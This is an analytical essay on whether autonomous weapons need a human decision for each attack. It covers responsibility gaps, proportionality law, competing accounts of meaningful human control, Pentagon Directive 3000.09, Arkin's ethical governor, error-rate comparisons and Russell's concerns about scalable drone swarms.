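1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it.
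2. When an autonomous weapon chooses to kill, the candidates are its designers, the commander who sent it and the machine itself.
3. The designers may have warned that the machine could choose badly, and cannot foresee everything it will learn. The commander did not choose the target and could not predict the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer.
4. Nobody can fairly take responsibility for these deaths, so it is unjust to use the weapon.

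Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for a wrongful killing for which no person can fairly be blamed. Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame. Sparrow thought that respect for an enemy requires, at the least, that somebody accept responsibility for taking their life.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, told the expert group in March that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

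One objection is that commanders can answer for the weapons they deploy. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is to blame for the bites, even without choosing the victims. A commander who activates a weapon without knowing what it will do is reckless, and one who knows its error rate has accepted the risk. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that it matters more whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, which makes governments responsible for regulating its design.

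Accepting a risk isn't quite the same as being to blame for a death, though. Suppose a munition attacks the wrong object once in 200 strikes. Two hundred commanders each launch one, all following the rules, and one munition kills a farmer on a tractor. All 200 took the same risk, so it is hard to blame the commander whose munition killed the farmer more than the other 199. If the risk was reasonable, perhaps nobody is to blame.

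But an ordinary guided missile might also miss once in 200 launches because a fin breaks, and few people think this makes guided missiles unjust. The dispute is over whether an autonomous weapon's mistake is more like a broken fin or a soldier's crime. Sparrow had in mind machines that learn and act on something like their own reasons. A munition that compares radar signals with a stored list is more like the guided missile. The argument is therefore weak against simple weapons and becomes stronger as software becomes harder to predict.

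Criminal law may hold no one liable for what an autonomous weapon does, even when someone is morally responsible. Human Rights Watch argued in a 2015 report, *Mind the Gap*, that commanders are liable for crimes by their subordinates, but a machine cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors could charge the commander directly, but they would usually have to prove intent, which is difficult if the weapon mistook a tractor for a tank. The state could still owe compensation.

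The ICRC takes a different approach from Sparrow, insisting that a person always decides whether to launch the weapon, even if people talk about the machine "deciding", and remains accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful. On this view, the task is to ensure that commanders know enough to bear the responsibility they already have. Adding a person to approve each strike is not enough by itself, because an operator could be blamed for harm they had no real power to prevent.

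### The argument from law

The legal argument usually starts from proportionality:

1. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
2. No formula determines when harm becomes excessive. Someone has to make a moral judgement about the particular circumstances.
3. The law assigns this judgement to the people who plan and decide on attacks, and they cannot pass it to a machine.
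4. A person must therefore make the judgement for every attack, and must know enough to make it.

The British ministry's 2011 note described distinction and proportionality as problems that are "difficult for a machine to solve". Article 36 objected that this wording implies that a solution exists. Lawyers and governments disagree about what to count on each side of a proportionality judgment and how to treat uncertainty. The law develops as people argue about these questions, act, and respond to each other's actions.

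Article 36 also argued that the law's authority depends on human choice. Customary law grows out of repeated choices to comply, and a choice to comply has value only if the person could have done otherwise. Nobody would want to deploy a machine that was free to break the rules, so letting machines make these judgements would change the nature of the law, even if the results were good. The ministry expected the necessary AI to arrive in less than 15 years, but Article 36's objection would still apply once it did.

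The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty rule applies. Human Rights Watch also argues that weapons which select and engage targets without meaningful human control would violate both. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself, so this argument is less secure than the one from proportionality.

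Military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher responded to the proportionality argument in 2013, arguing that a person can make the value judgement beforehand and leave the machine to apply it. A commander might decide that destroying a radar truck justifies a risk to one civilian at most, and set the weapon to hold its fire if it detects more. The commander has then already judged what is excessive, and the weapon only has to count civilians, perhaps more accurately than a tired soldier would.

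The ICRC points out that a target's value changes during a battle. At 6:00 a radar truck might be guarding the route of an air attack planned for noon, and destroying it might justify some risk to civilians. If the army calls off the air attack at 9:00, the truck is worth much less, but a munition still using the limit on civilian risk set at 6:00 would strike anyway. Counting nearby people also misses indirect harm that commanders have to consider, such as a district losing its water supply because the truck was parked beside a pumping station.

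The ICRC adds that commanders cannot excuse failing to take precautions by pointing to the speed of their weapon. The law may require them to use another weapon that lets someone intervene before the strike, if doing so is feasible and would reduce civilian harm.

Even so, the ICRC asks only that commanders judge every possible strike in advance, and tight limits can make this feasible. Where there are no civilians, commanders have little to weigh when judging proportionality. The legal argument therefore establishes only that an attack is unlawful if there are too many possible strikes for anyone to judge, not that someone must approve each strike separately.

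Judging whether an attack is lawful is hardest when the weapon is aimed at people. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief acting for personal gain keeps the protection of a civilian, but one who means to help the enemy is a lawful target while doing so. A sensor cannot measure that intention. Countries also interpret a white flag differently. Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A swarm that could not recognise surrender or injury might kill everyone it found, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

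### What makes control meaningful

If some control before activation can be enough, supporters need to say how much. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, another 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, starts from existing weapons. Nobody can recall an unguided bomb once it has left the aircraft, and the crew may never see what it hits. A standard so strict that hardly any weapon in history has met it isn't really about autonomy.

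Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed that operators should make informed and conscious decisions about using a weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that their action is lawful. They also required proper testing and training, which the advocacy group Article 36 had not listed. They did not require a separate decision about every target. Because their standard depends heavily on the law, an army that interprets the law loosely will think its operators need to know less.

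A 2020 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, focused on the controls that commanders and designers can set. They can limit the weapon's target types and its operating time and area, and include a way to deactivate it. They can control the surroundings with measures such as barriers and warnings that keep civilians away. They can also have someone supervise the weapon and intervene. The right combination depends on the situation. An inspector can check many of these measures, and it is much easier to confirm that a munition has a 20-minute timer than that an officer made a conscious decision.

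The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven started from theories of free will. According to one such theory, people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons, so that they would have acted differently if there had been a good reason to. In a 2018 article, they adapted this idea into two conditions for machines:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would be different too.
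- *Tracing*: for whatever the system does, there is at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible.

Neither condition mentions a button or a screen.

#### An operator who doesn't understand the system

Suppose an operator on a night shift uses a system that proposes attacks. A picture of a truck appears, labelled "mobile radar", and the operator approves the strike four seconds later. The operator does not know how the software distinguishes a radar truck from a water tanker, or that the picture is six minutes old.

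To test for tracking, suppose that a family has stopped beside the truck since the system took the picture. The operator wants to spare families and would refuse the strike if they knew about this one. Unless the software detects the family and stops, the strike goes ahead as it would have on an empty road. The operator's reasons then make no difference to it, so tracking fails.

Tracing fails for the operator, who doesn't understand what the system can do. It may still succeed for someone else, such as an officer who put the system into service knowing how often it is wrong and how little time the operators would take. But it may fail for everyone if the engineers assumed that the army would train the operators, and the army assumed that the software was reliable enough for untrained ones.

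#### A commander who sets narrow bounds

In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to destroy two radars on a dry lake bed where reconnaissance has shown no civilians all morning. The commander launches two munitions that home in on the signal of one model of military radar. Each can strike once, within 20 minutes and inside an area three kilometres across. The commander has studied the test results and knows what could confuse the munitions, but nobody will approve the individual strikes.

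The tracing condition is easy to satisfy here because the commander understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for using it. The tracking condition is harder to satisfy because the munitions cannot recognise a civilian. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their conditions to people, machines and procedures together, and the commander has already responded to the most important facts by choosing where and when to use the weapon.

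Suppose a bus drives onto the lake bed after ten minutes. If a lookout sees it and can call off the munitions, the system still responds to the commander's reasons, as tracking requires. Without a lookout or a data link, it does so only while the commander's forecast remains accurate. The 20-minute limit helps because it leaves less time for the forecast to go wrong.

The other accounts mostly agree about these cases, but for different reasons:

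| Account | Operator who doesn't understand the system | Commander who sets narrow bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Not meaningful: the operator acts, but lacks information | Meaningful only if the two strikes don't each need their own consideration |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Not meaningful: the decision is uninformed and the operator untrained | Meaningful |
| SIPRI and ICRC | Approval adds little, so control depends on the other limits | Strong limits on target, time and place, but weak supervision without a data link |

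On the tracking and tracing account, having a person approve each strike just before it happens is not sufficient for meaningful human control, and may not be necessary.

On this account, software that could respond to every morally relevant fact would satisfy the tracking condition with very little human involvement, and one well-informed officer could satisfy the tracing condition. Some supporters of human control will dislike that implication, and Asaro would still object that no human had considered the people who died. The account also leaves open how responsive a system has to be, and whose reasons count if the designers and the commander disagree.

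### Which weapons supporters would ban

These differences affect what supporters ask governments to do. Article 36 wants people to make legal decisions and reason morally about each attack, and would prohibit any weapon that does not allow this. Human Rights Watch has called for a ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons.

The ICRC is more permissive. Its August paper for governments explained that it aims to ban only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2026). Since 2021 it has asked states for a treaty with two prohibitions. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes the first as a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC expects this to include many weapons that use machine learning, and some swarms. The second would cover weapons designed or used to target people directly.

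All other autonomous weapons would be legal within limits:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A hotel where troops are staying would not qualify, nor would a bridge that they are about to cross.
- Users would have to limit the duration, the area and the number of strikes.
- Users could activate them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
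- A person would have to be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off, as far as this is feasible. Otherwise the weapon would need an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself.

Under these rules, a navy could keep its close-in guns for use against missiles on the open sea. An army could send the radar-seeking munitions to the lake bed but not over a city. It could not use an automatic gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line, even in a place where civilians never go. It could use autonomous weapons against a column of tanks in an empty desert, although the crews would die. The rules do not require a person to approve each strike.

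In a submission to the UN secretary-general, the ICRC wrote that human control should guide how states draft and interpret a treaty, even if the treaty does not explicitly require it.

Much of the practical disagreement with Article 36 is about what counts as one attack. Article 36 accepts that an attack may include several targets, but says control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration. The ICRC counts each engagement of a target as an attack, but holds that all these attacks begin when a person activates the weapon. If a weapon destroys ten parked tanks within a minute, one decision could satisfy both organisations. If the ten strikes happen over six hours, Article 36's approach suggests a new decision as circumstances change, whereas the ICRC's suggests a shorter time limit.

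In *Box I* (2025), Stop Killer Robots asks states to ban weapons aimed at people and to require meaningful human control over a wide range of other systems. It also proposes dropping the word "lethal" from the discussions, because whether a weapon kills depends on what happens when it strikes. In a later statement, the group added that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects unless the weapon is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

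The organisations agree most closely about weapons aimed at people. In August 2026 the ICRC and the UN secretary-general warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", a reference to machines targeting humans autonomously, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). The same month, the ICRC (2026) told the expert group that its draft reflected much of what states agreed on, but that a treaty would need several more elements, including a ban on weapons aimed at people.

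The ICRC held to this position in November, when the CCW's members agreed to work on an instrument without promising that it would be binding. On 24 November the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control, according to the ICRC's summary (2026). Nine days later, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, urged states to return to a specific ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

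## The case for autonomous weapons without a separate human decision for each attack

Governments that develop autonomous weapons mostly argue that nobody has to approve each attack separately, though few governments claim that people should have no part in decisions to kill. One argument for this position is that people have already judged the attack by designing and testing the weapon, writing the rules for its use and ordering its launch. The other is that machines may kill fewer civilians by mistake than people do, in which case requiring a person to approve each attack would lead to more deaths.

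The two arguments are independent, and they support different weapons. A commander can best judge an attack in advance when the weapon is a simple munition whose behaviour is predictable. To spare more civilians than a soldier would, a machine must respond well to things its commander did not foresee.

### Judgement exercised in advance

Someone judging an attack on a radar truck has to work out whether that type of vehicle is a military objective, how much risk to civilians destroying it would justify, how often the munition mistakes something else for it, and who is likely to be in the area that morning. People can answer all of these questions before the munition is above the truck. Testers can spend months measuring the munition's mistakes. Lawyers can help write the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may use its weapons. The officer who orders the launch then decides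 whether the test results and the rules fit the area and the day.

The argument runs as follows:

1. A person must judge whether an attack is justified.
2. One judgement can cover many attacks if the person understands what those attacks will be like.
3. Design, testing, rules of engagement and the order to deploy can together cover every strike that a well-bounded weapon might make.
4. A person has therefore judged each strike, and does not need to approve it again just beforehand.

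Defenders can add that the earlier judgement is often better, and that moving the decision to the last moment can give it to someone who knows less. An officer planning at 6:00 may have a legal adviser, a map of the district's clinics and time to ask for more reconnaissance, while an operator who gets a request at 11:40 may have one picture and a few seconds.

Armies already delegate to people in this way. A commander who orders a platoon to destroy any tank that enters a valley does not approve each shot. But the soldiers still exercise some judgement on the spot, because they can hold their fire without new orders if a crew climbs out with raised hands. A homing torpedo is a closer comparison, because the captain who fires it relies entirely on having judged correctly what else is in the water. The argument therefore depends mostly on its second and third steps, which concern how well anyone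 can understand attacks that have not happened yet.

Some governments would let each state decide how humans control its weapons. Russia told other CCW members in September 2026 that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but that states should choose the forms and methods of that control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. Turkey's view that control need not be constant or direct would also leave states some choice.

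### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The United States has turned this argument into detailed rules. Directive 3000.09, first issued by the Pentagon in 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to an American paper of August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The judgement is about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. An officer who launches a radar-hunting munition could therefore satisfy the requirement without seeing its target.

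According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), the US mission to the United Nations acknowledged in 2016 that the vagueness is deliberate. The vagueness allows one rule to cover both a ship's gun and a torpedo, but it also makes it hard to name a weapon that would break the rule.

Other provisions are more definite. A weapon must stop or ask an operator if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and, since the January 2023 update, the intended area. In a commentary on the update in *Noteworthy*, Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on both. Testers must also try the weapon against an enemy who adapts to it. But the update softened the standard for testing, which once had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as intended and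 now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does.

#### Who reviews which weapons

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. If developers later make substantial changes to the algorithms, targets, missions or intended surroundings, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

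Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only objects.
- Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or ships, under the same two conditions.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

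The ship's close-in gun is therefore exempt, while the radar-seeking munition needs both reviews. The drone that finishes its approach after losing its link is also exempt, unless its software allows it to choose a different target. The directive does not cover mines, so if the navy introduced CAPTOR today and classed it as a mine, it would need neither review, even though it selects which submarine to attack.

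These reviews are a large part of the advance judgement that would replace judgement at the time of the attack, but outsiders cannot check how well they work. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. Either no programme had met the criteria or the deputy secretary of defence had waived the review, which the directive allows in cases of "urgent military need". After the 2023 update, officials would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons they had reviewed or planned to review. Congress has since required notice of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

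#### The order to update it

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), aims to speed up the use of AI while keeping systems "controllable" and within the chain of command. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the latest version of the directive known to be public is from January 2023.

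A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked about safeguards if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' use of judgement. Others want the directive to cover more. The 2023 text excludes software that is not a weapon system, and *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

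In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that officials said some Pentagon AI weapons projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (NPR, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Meanwhile, an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for the department's planned Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

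### Selecting and verifying a target

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal analysis, gives some support to defenders of judgement in advance but also raises a serious difficulty for them. In military doctrine, target selection has many stages. Staff start with a large pool of possible targets and narrow it using military, legal and other criteria until commanders approve some for attack. An autonomous weapon does only the last part, such as matching an object to a profile that people wrote. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon. The useful question is therefore how people and the machine divide the work.

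The difficulty comes from the duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari breaks this duty into four parts. For the officer who launches a munition at 6:00 and the truck it finds at 11:40, the parts divide roughly as follows.

| Part of the duty | What the officer can do at 6:00 | What remains at 11:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Study reconnaissance of the area | Observe the truck and its surroundings |
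| Assess its reliability | Learn how often the munition confuses trucks | Judge how clear this reading is |
| Characterise the target legally | Decide that this type of truck is a military objective | Check that nothing has changed this truck's status |
| Single out the target | Nothing, because no particular truck is in view | Pick out this truck |

The law protects actual people and objects, so the duty lasts until someone or something has singled out the specific target. Sari argues that an officer therefore cannot fully meet this duty when activating the weapon. The same applies to proportionality, since nobody can weigh civilian harm against the value of a target before establishing that the target is military.

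This conflicts with the ICRC's view that the user must complete the legal assessment before activation. It also undermines the third step of the argument from judgement in advance, because some verification always remains. Either a person does it shortly before the strike, which amounts to a human decision point, or the machine does it. A defender who chooses the machine can no longer say that people have made the whole judgement, and must show that the machine does its part reliably.

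The word "feasible" partly resolves the problem, because an officer who has checked everything that anyone could check may have done all that the law requires. But the law may also require the officer to choose a weapon that allows a later check, as the ICRC argues about fast weapons.

### A rule about uses, not weapons

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article published in the *Texas National Security Review* in December 2025, argues that an inability to tell soldiers from civilians does not in itself make autonomous weapons unlawful, contrary to what critics often say. The principle of distinction mainly governs how people use weapons. A weapon that often confuses tanks with heavy construction vehicles may be unlawful to use near a building site but lawful in an empty valley.

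The article argues that in a war between uniformed armies, much of the targeting task is recognising objects. A missile that homes in on radar signals only has to recognise those signals, and if it is reliable, its mistakes are predictable. A commander who knows that construction vehicles can trigger an anti-tank weapon can check whether any are nearby. Even if some are, the attack may be lawful if the enemy tanks are important enough and no other available weapon would be more discriminating.

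The article also answers the objection that machines cannot read a soldier's intentions. The law protects a combatant who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and attackers do not have to guess at unexpressed intentions. To surrender, soldiers lay down their arms and raise their hands, ships lower their flags and pilots waggle their aircraft's wings. According to the article, machines can reliably recognise such signals, and some existing platforms already do. This is a good reply to the objection, but it helps less when a soldier never notices the drone and so never raises his hands, or when armies disagree about what a white flag means.

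Wounded soldiers are a harder case. The law protects those who can no longer defend themselves, if the attacker ought to recognise that they cannot. A soldier clearing a trench can hear screams and look before firing, whereas a helicopter crew may see only shapes. The article relies on the *Rendulic rule*, which comes from the trial of German generals after the Second World War. Lothar Rendulic had devastated northern Norway, expecting a Soviet advance that never came, and the court judged his decision by what he could reasonably have known at the time. By the same standard, a helicopter crew is not legally required to notice signs that only a soldier on the ground could detect.

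This reasoning is awkward when applied to machines, because if an army replaces the infantry in the trench with munitions that cannot recognise a wounded man, fewer wounded men are protected, even though nobody ignored information they had. The duty to choose weapons that reduce civilian harm does not fully solve this problem, because the wounded men are soldiers. The article refutes the claim that autonomous weapons are unlawful however they are used, but whether a particular launch is lawful still depends on what its commander could foresee.

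### When an earlier judgement goes stale

Tan describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. A person has chosen this specific group, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones would have to hunt for them one by one. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour could by then be anywhere within ten kilometres, an area of more than 300 square kilometres that may also contain tractors, lorries and tanks belonging to other forces. Tan thinks such a search arguably breaks the link to the original human judgement, and that the directive does not settle whether it is allowed.

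An officer's judgement that an area is free of civilians goes out of date faster in some places than in others. Suppose the ground around a radar truck is free of civilians at 6:00, and that in each ten minutes there is a 2% chance that this stops being true. The chance that the judgement is out of date is about 4% after 20 minutes and about 50% (1 − 0.98<sup>34</sup>) by 11:40, after 34 such periods. On an empty stretch of sea, the chance for each ten minutes might be a hundred times smaller, which would make the chance at 11:40 less than 1%.

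If the officer accepts a 5% chance that their information is out of date, the truck munition can search for about 25 minutes. The officer could then check new reconnaissance before launching another. An officer who set a limit of several hours would mostly be guessing, but with limits this short, a person who judges in advance knows nearly as much as one who approves each strike, and may have thought harder about the decision.

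Nobody knows the true figure for a given road or village, and an enemy can raise it by moving trucks into towns once the search has started. Lawyers have not agreed on a limit either. Sari notes that in 2021 researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute left open how long a legal assessment stays valid after activation and whether someone has to keep it current.

### Arkin's case for machines

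Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* that a machine could behave better than human soldiers without being perfect, because people behave so badly in war. In a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq, about one in ten reported unnecessarily hitting or kicking civilians or damaging their property. Fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and those who were very angry were more likely to mistreat them.

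He argued that a robot does not fear death, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it has seen, even at the risk of being shot first. It also does not get angry or want revenge when a friend dies. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, as the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* seem to have done in 1988 when they mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed 290 people. Software need not have this tendency. Finally, a robot serving alongside soldiers could record and report their crimes, which might make them behave better.

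Comparing autonomous weapons with infantry makes them look better than they should. For many missions, the alternative is a drone with a remote operator, who is also safe and has no need to fire first. Arkin's point about fear is a reason to keep soldiers out of danger, which both kinds of drone do. The remote operator can still be angry, tired or misled by fixed expectations. These faults matter, but they are smaller than the survey might suggest, since it covered people who were being shot at. An autonomous weapon also lacks pity, and would not have spared Orwell's half-dressed soldier unless someone had planned for such a case in advance.

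#### The ethical governor

Arkin did not want to rely on robots behaving well by themselves. His team designed an *ethical governor*, a program that sits between a robot's ordinary control software and its weapons and can block an attack. The name comes from the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The weapon is locked by default, and the governor works through these steps:

1. The control software proposes an attack, for example on a truck.
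2. The governor converts sensor readings and other data into statements it can reason about, such as "this is a radar truck" and "it is beside a cemetery".
3. It compares these with a list of prohibitions that people have written, based on the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. If the attack would violate any of them, the weapon stays locked.
4. It looks for an instruction in the mission's orders that requires an attack on such a target. Without one, the weapon stays locked even if nothing prohibits the attack.
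5. It estimates the harm to civilians and their property for different weapons, aiming points and firing positions, and looks for the option that would destroy the target with the least harm. If even that option exceeds the limit set for a target of this importance, the weapon stays locked.
6. If the attack has passed every test, the governor unlocks the weapon.

The design also requires the operator to accept responsibility before the mission, and the system records any decision to override the governor. If an attack does more harm than the governor predicted, the robot restricts its own use of weapons for the rest of the mission, in a crude imitation of guilt.

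In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor program kept its weapons locked. Arkin's team based the scenario on a 2006 case in Afghanistan, where American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The program reproduced a restraint that programmers could write down because people had already shown it.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step. If the software labels a water tanker "radar truck", the governor will unlock the weapon even if every later step works perfectly. If the labels are wrong in 3% of cases, always in a way that makes an attack look lawful, the robot will attack wrongly in 3% of cases without ever breaking a rule. Better image recognition since 2009 has made the labels more accurate, but an enemy who knows the rules can still disguise a truck. The fifth step also needs a limit on civilian harm that someone set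 in advance, and that limit can become outdated when the value of the target changes.

Arkin expected such machines to work only in narrow situations and alongside soldiers. He supported a moratorium until they could meet his standard, but not a permanent ban.

#### The American paper of 2018

In March 2018 the United States submitted a paper on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies to the expert group. It argued that automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. It also said that munitions can destroy or disable themselves if they miss, that software can help commanders notice civilians and predict the effects of a strike, and that forces protected by robots have less need to return fire at once.

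Few of these benefits require a weapon to choose its own target. A shell that disables itself protects farmers years later whether a person or a machine aimed it, and a missile can steer precisely to a truck that a person picked. Russia's delegate made a similar claim in September 2026, saying that autonomous weapons had large advantages for complying with humanitarian law. The case for removing the separate human decision holds only if the machine chooses better than the person would, or at least if waiting for the person does harm.

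### What a compulsory hand-off might cost

Suppose that operators would attack wrongly in 4% of cases and a machine in 2%. Over 1,000 attacks, a law that required operators to choose every target would lead to 40 wrongful attacks instead of 20. Someone who supports such a law on grounds of dignity has to accept the deaths caused by the 20 additional attacks, and should acknowledge this openly.

In most designs with a human decision point, however, the machine identifies a target and the person can only approve or refuse the attack. Unless the delay endangers civilians, the person cannot add to the wrongful attacks the machine proposes. If the operator refuses half of the 20 wrongful attacks, 10 remain, fewer than either the operators or the machine would carry out alone.

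Requiring an operator's approval does harm when the operator refuses lawful attacks by mistake. Suppose the operator wrongly refuses 49 of the 980 lawful proposals. If the army gives up on those targets, the enemy keeps 49 vehicles, which may go on to kill people. If the army shells them with artillery instead, and one barrage in four kills a civilian, about 12 civilians die. If each wrongful strike by the machine would also have killed one civilian, the operator's refusals have saved 10 civilians and led to the deaths of about 12. More accurate artillery, or an operator who makes fewer mistaken refusals, could reverse the result.

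Defenders of autonomous weapons cannot show that requiring human approval for each attack causes more deaths just by showing that machines have a lower error rate. They also need to know how often people catch the machine's mistakes, and what an army does when it cannot attack in the way it wanted.

Critics also worry that commanders may order more attacks if no pilot is at risk and no operator has to watch. Even if a machine halved the error rate, wrongful attacks would increase if the total number of attacks more than doubled. For example, operators who err in 4% of 1,000 attacks make 40 wrongful attacks, while a machine that errs in 2% of 3,000 makes 60. Defenders can reply that an accurate weapon may need fewer attempts to destroy each target, and that governments, not weapons, decide how much to fight. Commanders ordering more attacks and accurate weapons needing fewer are both plausible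 effects, and their relative size would depend on the war.

### What is known about error rates

Nobody has published a comparison of people and autonomous weapons attacking the same kinds of target in the same conditions. Even the error rate for people is highly uncertain. After visiting the sites of 103 air strikes by the American-led coalition in northern Iraq, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2017 that about one in five had killed civilians. The coalition's own figures implied about one in 157. The journalists worked in only a few areas, which may not have been typical, but a 31-fold gap is too large for anyone to say with confidence whether a machine with a known error rate would do better or worse than people.

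Machines are easier to test, but the results may not hold in other conditions. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising missiles. It seemed to work well on images taken at one angle. It was right perhaps 25% of the time on images from a different sensor at another angle, although its confidence estimate was 90%. Newer software might well pass that test, but on a battlefield the enemy chooses many of the conditions and has good reason to choose ones that the testers did not try.

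Rare errors also take many tests to rule out. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials. The results apply to the conditions tested, so a new camera, a software update or a change from desert to snow may mean repeating many of the trials. The Pentagon recognises this problem and requires a new review of substantially modified weapons, but that rule also gives developers a reason to describe their changes as minor.

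An average error rate can also hide how errors are distributed. If 1,000 soldiers each have a 2% chance of misjudging a situation, they will usually make about 20 scattered mistakes. But if 1,000 munitions run the same software, an enemy disguise that fools one can fool all of them on the same day.

A useful comparison would use recordings of real attacks in which investigators later established who and what was at the site. Researchers would show the same recordings to trained operators, to the weapon's software, and to operators who see the software's advice, then count the wrongful attacks each would make and the lawful ones each would miss. The recordings would have to include disguised vehicles, surrendering soldiers and civilians who arrive late. Armed forces hold most of the necessary recordings, but few have investigated enough of their own strikes to know who and what was there.

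## The case that human control leaves the worst dangers in place

Most arguments for and against human control concern mistakes, such as a munition that misidentifies a tractor as a tank. Some critics think the worst dangers come from deliberate misuse. A human decision point helps only if the person deciding is trying to act lawfully. A *careless user* means to obey the law but hurries, misjudges or trusts bad information. A *malicious user* wants the unlawful result and will approve every request from the system.

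### One decision and thousands of deaths

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the best-known opponents of lethal autonomous weapons, but his reasons differ from those of most campaigners. In Zeta Alpha's interview *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*, Russell recalls telling Human Rights Watch that he didn't really agree with its arguments. He was alarmed by the number of weapons one person could use.

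An attack by 10,000 riflemen needs 10,000 willing people, and remotely piloted drones need pilots. Autonomous weapons need nobody to steer them or find the target. Russell told a House of Lords committee that one person or a small group can therefore launch as many as they can afford (UK Parliament, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023). The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) calls a weapon scalable if its user can increase its impact just by having more of it, and treats this as more important strategically than any superiority in combat. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* adds that cheap, scalable weapons may make wars easier to start, because expense and loss of life have sometimes discouraged governments from fighting.

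Russell told the committee that tens of thousands of small armed drones, or conceivably millions, could kill as many people as a hydrogen bomb, and that they could spread around the world as rifles do. He put the number of AK-47s outside government hands at about 100 million. He also thought that such a weapon might eventually cost as little as a landmine, about £6. Small attack drones have cost far more than that in Ukraine, but the argument also holds at higher prices. At $500 each, 10,000 drones would cost $5 million, less than the $9 million that Russell quoted to Breaking Defense for one new American tank. The drones would still have to get past jamming, nets and guns, though a city's residents usually have none of these.

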